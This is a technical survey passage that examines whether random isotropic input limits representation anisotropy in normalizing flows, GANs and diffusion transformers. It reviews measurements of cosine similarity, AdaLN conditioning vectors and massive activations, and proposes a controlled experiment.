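*Lost in State Space* suggests that Mamba's state becomes anisotropic because each token adds a vector in roughly the same direction and the state fades slowly. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If the state keeps 99% of its value at each step, the ratio of squared offset to variance eventually becomes 199 times as large in the state as in the added vectors. Added vectors with a mean cosine of 0.05 would then produce states with a mean cosine of about 0.91. The paper did not test this explanation, and Mamba-130M was the only state-space model it studied.

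## Models that start from random isotropic input

The other half of Mickus and colleagues' conjecture is that partly random, isotropic input limits anisotropy inside normalizing flows, GANs and diffusion models. They offered no derivation or measurement to support it. Many recent diffusion models are transformers, and these are the most informative test of this half of the conjecture because they take noise as input and process it through a residual stream.

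### Where the noise comes in

A normalizing flow is a network that can run in both directions. To generate an image, it starts from a vector $z$ of standard Gaussian noise, with as many entries as the image has numbers, and computes the image $x$ layer by layer. Training runs the layers in reverse, from real images to $z$, and adjusts them to raise

$$\log p(x) = \log \mathcal N(z; 0, I) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right| .$$

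The first term is higher when $z$ is close to the origin, where Gaussian noise is densest. The second term keeps the network from shrinking every image to a point. The input is entirely random during generation but not random at all during training.

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns a random latent vector into an image, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Only the generator takes random input, and often only part of its input is random. BigGAN combines the noise with a vector for the desired class. In StyleGAN, the network that produces the image starts from a learned constant, so the mean cosine similarity between the representations of different images is exactly 1 at its input. The latent vector enters higher up, where it rescales the layers' activations.

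A diffusion model learns to remove noise. *Sprint* (2025) uses a common training recipe that mixes an image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon ,$$

for a time $t$ between 0 and 1. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and works down to $t = 0$ in steps. If the data have variance 1 in each coordinate, noise makes up 90% of the input's variance at $t = 0.75$, half at $t = 0.5$ and 10% at $t = 0.25$. In the last steps the input is almost a finished image. The network usually also receives the time and a class or text prompt, neither of which is noise.

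### The case for a limit

Token embeddings are parameters, so training can give them a common offset if that lowers the loss. Some tokens are also far more common than others, which makes the input uneven even if the embedding table is not. Training cannot change a fixed noise distribution, so its mean stays at zero and its variance stays equal in every direction.

In a residual network, the noise would also remain a term in every later sum. Suppose a hidden state has 1,000 coordinates and starts as noise with variance 1 in each. To reach a mean cosine of 0.9 without changing the variance, the layers above must add a shared offset three times as long as the noise. If each layer could add at most a tenth of the noise's length, the mean cosine three layers up could not exceed about 0.09. Small updates can therefore keep the lowest layers nearly isotropic and can also make the highest layers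 resemble an anisotropic output.

The same argument applies from the output end of a flow. The last state of a well-trained flow is an image, and images are far from isotropic. Their pixel values share an offset, and neighbouring pixels tend to rise and fall together, so a few directions hold most of the variance. If each layer changes the state only a little, the states near the output must therefore be anisotropic too, whatever the input noise looked like. The fixed input guarantees isotropy only at the start of the network, and how far it extends depends on the layers.

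### What a single layer can undo

A single linear layer can make the variance uneven. Suppose two-dimensional Gaussian noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, and a learned map multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1. The variances become 100 and 1, and IsoScore falls from 1 to 0.02. The map is invertible, so a flow could contain it. The mean cosine stays at zero because a linear map without a bias keeps the noise centred on the origin.

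Diffusion transformers begin with such a map, which also changes the number of dimensions. The original model of this kind, DiT, works on a compressed image of 32 by 32 positions with four numbers each. The DiT-XL/2 version cuts this grid into patches of two by two positions, and a learned linear map turns the 16 numbers in each patch into a hidden state with 1,152 coordinates. The model then adds a fixed vector for the patch's position. Unlike a table of word vectors, this map limits how isotropic the first hidden states can be. At any one position, they can vary in at most 16 of the 1,152 dimensions, so their IsoScore is at most $15/1151$, or about 0.013, even though the noise is perfectly isotropic in its own 16 dimensions.

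A nonlinear step can create an offset. Consider a wide network with random weights and no biases, in which each layer applies a linear map and then ReLU. If $c_k$ is the cosine between two inputs' vectors after layer $k$, then

$$c_{k+1} = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big[\sqrt{1-c_k^2} + c_k\,(\pi - \arccos c_k)\Big].$$

Two independent Gaussian inputs with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so $c_0 = 0$. The recurrence then gives 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 for the first three layers, and the values approach 1 with depth. The first value also follows from the size of the offset, because a standard Gaussian variable has a mean of 0.40 and a mean square of 0.5 after ReLU, and $0.40^2/0.5$ is 0.32.

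Residual connections slow the rise in mean cosine. If each layer's output passes through another random matrix and is added to a residual stream of the same norm, the mean cosine rises to 0.16, 0.28 and 0.38 over three layers. If the outputs had a tenth of the stream's norm, the first layer would raise it to only 0.003.

### The cone effect

Measurements on untrained networks show the same tendency. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use the term "cone effect" for the concentration of a network's output vectors in a narrow range of directions. They studied models that represent images and texts in a shared space, where the two kinds of vector end up in separate regions. They attribute this separation partly to each encoder having its own cone before training begins.

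They computed the mean cosine between all pairs of 5,000 final-layer vectors from each of three networks: a convolutional ResNet-18 and the image and text transformers of OpenAI's CLIP. The real inputs were captioned photographs. For the noise test, they gave the image networks Gaussian noise and the text network random token sequences.

| Network | Trained, real input | Untrained, real input | Untrained, noise |
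|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Image transformer | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Text transformer | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Random isotropic input increased anisotropy in the untrained image networks, by a wide margin in the transformer. One likely reason is that noise pictures all look alike once a network averages over their patches. The differences between patches cancel out, whereas a photograph may be bright or dark as a whole. Averaging 50 independent patch vectors would raise the mean cosine from 0.25 to 0.94. The cosines also varied much less for noise pictures than for photographs (standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.21), which fits this explanation.

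In the text transformer, random input lowered the mean cosine similarity. This fits the conjecture better, although the input was random token IDs rather than Gaussian noise. CLIP also takes its text vector from an end marker that every caption shares. A random sequence may lack this marker, which could explain part of the drop.

Liang and colleagues also tested simpler networks on 512-dimensional Gaussian noise. Without an activation function, depth had little effect on the mean cosine. Adding one made the mean cosine rise quickly, to 0.99 after two layers of sigmoids, whose outputs are always positive. They also proved that a wide random ReLU layer very probably raises the cosine between two fixed vectors, unless that cosine is already too high given how much the vectors differ in length.

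Their proof allows for random biases, which also contribute an offset. For two perpendicular inputs of length 1, the shared bias in their setting makes the expected dot product half the expected squared length, so the cosine is about 0.5 before ReLU is applied. The recurrence without biases shows that ReLU alone is also sufficient.

These results weaken the argument from the input, but they cannot show whether it holds for trained generative models. The table includes only final-layer vectors, each representing a whole image or text, and mean cosine does not measure how evenly variance is spread across directions. Training also lowered the mean cosine of all three networks on real input, so the effect may be smaller in trained networks.

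### Uneven sensitivity in GANs

GANs offer evidence from trained models, though about a different property. Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured how quickly a generated image changes as the latent vector moves. For a small step $\delta$ from a latent vector $z$, the squared distance between the two images is approximately

$$d^2(z, z+\delta) \approx \delta^\top H(z)\,\delta .$$

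Each eigenvalue of the matrix $H$ corresponds to one of a set of perpendicular latent directions, and a large eigenvalue means that a small step in that direction changes the image a lot. Wang and Ponce measured image distance with a metric that approximates human judgements of similarity, and applied the method to several families of GANs, including BigGAN and StyleGAN.

In every model, the eigenvalues spanned five to ten orders of magnitude, and a few directions accounted for most of the change. In a test with 185 participants, 93.5% reported a change along the most sensitive directions and 48.5% along the least sensitive ones, even though the steps in the sensitive directions were five to ten times shorter. This unevenness is hard to see along random directions because each one mixes sensitive and insensitive ones. In BigGAN's 256-dimensional latent space, the standard deviation of the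 rate of change along random directions should be only about 9% of the standard deviation of the eigenvalues.

Sensitivity and the variance of hidden states coincide only in a linear network. If a layer computes $h = Az$ from standard Gaussian noise, the covariance of $h$ is $AA^\top$ and the sensitivity matrix is proportional to $A^\top A$, and these have the same non-zero eigenvalues. A nonlinear layer can break the link. Suppose two latent coordinates $z_1$ and $z_2$ produce the hidden state

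$$h = \big(\cos 100z_1,\ \sin 100z_1,\ \cos 10z_2,\ \sin 10z_2\big).$$

The network is 100 times as sensitive to $z_1$ as to $z_2$, as measured by the eigenvalues of $H$. But the points are spread evenly around two circles, all four coordinates have nearly the same variance, and IsoScore is almost exactly 1.

Real GANs are probably closer to the linear case than this. Wang and Ponce compared $H$ at different latent vectors and found that mostly the same directions were sensitive everywhere. The average correlation between positions was 0.93 on a logarithmic scale in BigGAN and 0.64 to 0.73 in the original latent space of the two StyleGANs. They also note that the most sensitive directions roughly correspond to the leading principal components of inner layers, which other researchers had used to edit images. That makes uneven hidden states likely, but they did not measure mean cosine or IsoScore.

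Training made BigGAN's response to isotropic noise less even. In the trained network, the directions that the first layers amplify most are also the ones that later layers amplify. When Wang and Ponce shuffled the network's weights and kept the noise distribution the same, this alignment disappeared, the eigenvalues became more even, and the largest one shrank. They suggest that gradient descent may align successive layers, or that the GAN may have learned that real images vary in few ways.

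### A shared signal in diffusion transformers

All patches of an image share the same timestep and prompt. If a diffusion model adds a vector for either one to every patch, that vector is a common offset, no matter how random the patches are. According to *On the Asymptotic Redundancy of Timestep Conditioning in Diffusion Models* (2026), models typically add the timestep to their internal representations or use it to rescale them.

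DiT and many of its successors use adaptive layer normalization (AdaLN). A small network computes three vectors from the time $t$ and the condition $c$: a scale $\gamma$, a shift $\beta$ and a factor $\alpha$. A layer then updates the hidden state $h$ of each patch by

$$h \;\leftarrow\; h + \alpha \odot f\big((1+\gamma)\odot \mathrm{LN}(h) + \beta\big),$$

where $f$ is a sublayer. The three vectors are the same for every patch. Even if the normalized hidden states were perfectly isotropic, the shift would give the sublayer's input an offset, and the sublayer could write the result into the residual stream. At every layer, then, the model has a way to add an offset that doesn't depend on the noise.

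In *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*, Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the vectors AdaLN uses to compute these quantities. For image models trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they compared the vectors for different classes at the same time step, with and without the time embedding.

| Model | How the condition enters | Mean cosine, class plus time | Mean cosine, class alone |
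|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | AdaLN | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| SiT | AdaLN | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| MDT | AdaLN | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LightningDiT | AdaLN | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Model-Guidance | AdaLN | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| REPA | AdaLN | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| U-ViT | Concatenation | 0.98 | 0.002 |

Pham and colleagues suggest that training favours condition vectors that stay stable across time steps, which pulls them into similar directions. But much of the similarity has a simpler cause, which is that the same time vector is added to every class vector. In REPA, the rise in similarity from 0.52 to 0.99 implies a shared offset about 13 times as long as the one in the class vectors alone. U-ViT's class vectors have almost no shared offset until the time vector is added. In the AdaLN models, the class vectors already share a large offset, which the time embedding can't explain.

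The condition vectors also vary unevenly across coordinates. In the ImageNet models, most of the variance between classes lies in 15 to 20 of 1,152 coordinates. Setting the 448 smallest coordinates of REPA's condition vectors to zero left FID, the standard error measure for generated images (lower is better), almost unchanged at 7.2. Setting the eight largest to zero raised it to 524. This doesn't show whether the model needs the offset or the differences between classes, since both are large in the same coordinates.

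None of these figures describes the hidden states themselves. The time vector also counts as an offset only within one time step. If a sample contains many time steps, the part of the vector that changes between them adds to the variance instead.

### Massive activations in every patch

Gan, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations*, found massive activations in the hidden states of every patch, always in the same one or two coordinates. These activations therefore affect the mean cosine much more than they do in language models, where most pairs of tokens do not share them.

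In Stable Diffusion 3.5, one coordinate averaged −44.5 and varied by only about 0.5 between patches, while the median coordinate had a magnitude of 0.21. The large coordinate adds about 1,980 to the squared length of the common offset. If the squares of all other coordinates sum to less than that, which seems likely given the small median, the mean cosine between patches is above 0.5. The coordinate has little effect on IsoScore because it barely varies. Flux, another image generator, has two large coordinates, averaging 40.7 and −31.6. The second varies considerably between patches, so it probably also makes the variance uneven.

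Gan and colleagues tested one consequence of a high mean cosine, though they didn't report the mean cosine itself. They used hidden states to match corresponding points in different photographs, such as the ears of two cats. With Flux's raw hidden states, 29.9% of the matches were correct. Applying the model's own AdaLN step, which reduces the large coordinates, raised this to 65.3%, and setting the remaining large coordinates to zero raised it to 67.1%. A shared offset that hid the differences between patches would explain these gains, although AdaLN also rescales all the other coordinates.

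Stable Diffusion 2.1 also starts from noise, but its hidden states have no comparable values. It is a U-Net, a mostly convolutional design that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it. Something other than random input must cause the difference between the two designs.

AdaLN is a plausible source of the large values, which occur in the coordinates where the factor $\alpha$ is largest. But $\alpha$ multiplies the sublayer's output, so it enlarges a coordinate's mean and its variation between patches by the same proportion. To get −44.5 with so little variation, the sublayers must produce nearly the same number for every patch before $\alpha$ multiplies their outputs. The shift $\beta$ could cause this.

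Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tracked massive activations through training and generation in *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*. In DiT-XL, these activations were present in all inner layers and had appeared before 50,000 training steps. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) also reports them in all layers and across model sizes. In Stable Diffusion 3, the largest value stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts, but it grew steadily during generation as the share of noise in the input fell.

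The last of these observations supports the conjecture best, because the large value was smallest when the input was most random. But the time embedding changes with the noise, and Gan, Zhao and colleagues attribute the growth to the embedding, which affects $\alpha$ directly. One could separate the two by holding the embedding fixed while varying the noise, though the model would then receive combinations that never occurred in training.

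The offset affects the generated images. When Gan, Zhao and colleagues set the large coordinates to zero in one layer, the subject and layout survived but fine detail deteriorated. Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, dispute that the effect is limited to detail. They selected the coordinates with the largest absolute mean over patches, which are the largest coordinates of that image's common offset, and set them to zero at every layer and time step. Image quality and agreement with the prompt collapsed in all five models they tested, while zeroing the same number of coordinates with the smallest means had little effect. Their much broader intervention may explain most of the disagreement.

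Turri and colleagues also found that these coordinates vary across an image. In FLUX.2-klein, splitting the patches into two groups by 12 of them roughly separated the main subject from the background. At the best layer, the overlap with an independently computed outline was about 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the 12 coordinates with the smallest means. The same coordinates can therefore contribute to both the common offset and clusters.

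### Without a time embedding

If the time embedding caused the whole offset, removing it should make the hidden states isotropic. Some models have no time embedding. A network can infer the time from the noisy image by estimating how much noise the image contains. For pure noise in DiT's 4,096 input numbers, the standard error of a variance estimate is only about 2%. *On the Asymptotic Redundancy of Timestep Conditioning in Diffusion Models* examines, in theory and in experiments, whether a separate time signal adds anything once the model has the noisy image.

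*Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) studies a very deep diffusion transformer with neither AdaLN nor an explicit time embedding. Linear models fitted at each layer could predict the time from the mean of the image patches and, after a few layers that process images and text together, from the mean of the text tokens too. The time could be predicted even from the early image states of an untrained network. The paper also describes the token mean as a "collapse-prone direction", meaning one along which tokens can become indistinguishable.

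This makes sense if the network needs the same information everywhere. It has to use the noise level at every patch, and a shared vector is a simple way to provide it. But the time could be decoded from an offset of any size, so the result does not show how large the mean is compared with the variation around it.

Evenness of variance also depends on training. *Elucidating Representation Degradation Problem in Diffusion Model Training* (2026) trained the same small vision transformer for diffusion with a standard method and with a new one called RPDM. Both runs used the same small photographs and 400,000 training steps. Across noise levels, effective rank was substantially higher with RPDM in the deeper layers, and the gap was largest in the last one. Both versions received noisy images, so the input alone can't determine how isotropic the layers become.

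It is unclear whether more even variance improves a diffusion model. *DiverseDiT++* (2026) bases part of its theory on the hypothesis that prediction error falls as effective rank rises, but does not derive this result.

### An experiment that would isolate the input

Comparing a language model with an image generator changes the data, the training objective and often the architecture as well as the input. A fair test would train copies of one transformer on the same images, with the same task of recovering the clean image, and vary only how the input is degraded:

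- One copy receives images mixed with isotropic Gaussian noise.
- Another receives images mixed with the same total amount of noise, concentrated in a few directions.
- A third receives images that have lost detail in a fixed way, such as by blurring.

None of the copies should have a time embedding, a prompt or a class label. The second copy is needed because Mickus and colleagues describe the input as both random and isotropic, and either property could matter without the other. If they are right, the first copy should have the lowest anisotropy in its inner layers, and the difference should be clearest near the input. The training noise would have to make up a large share of the input, and all copies would need similar accuracy, since a model that fails at its task may also have unusual geometry.

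Measured anisotropy also depends on which hidden states are compared. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports high cosine similarity between patches of the same photograph in most layers of three vision transformers, and subtracts each image's mean to show how the remaining similarity changes with depth. Patches from different photographs may be less similar. Measuring mean cosine and IsoScore both within and across images would show whether an offset is specific to one image or shared across the whole layer.

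No one seems to have published this comparison for trained models. The noise test by Liang and colleagues comes closest because it changes the input to the same networks, but those networks were untrained. The RPDM comparison uses trained models and holds the input fixed, so it tests the effect of training instead.
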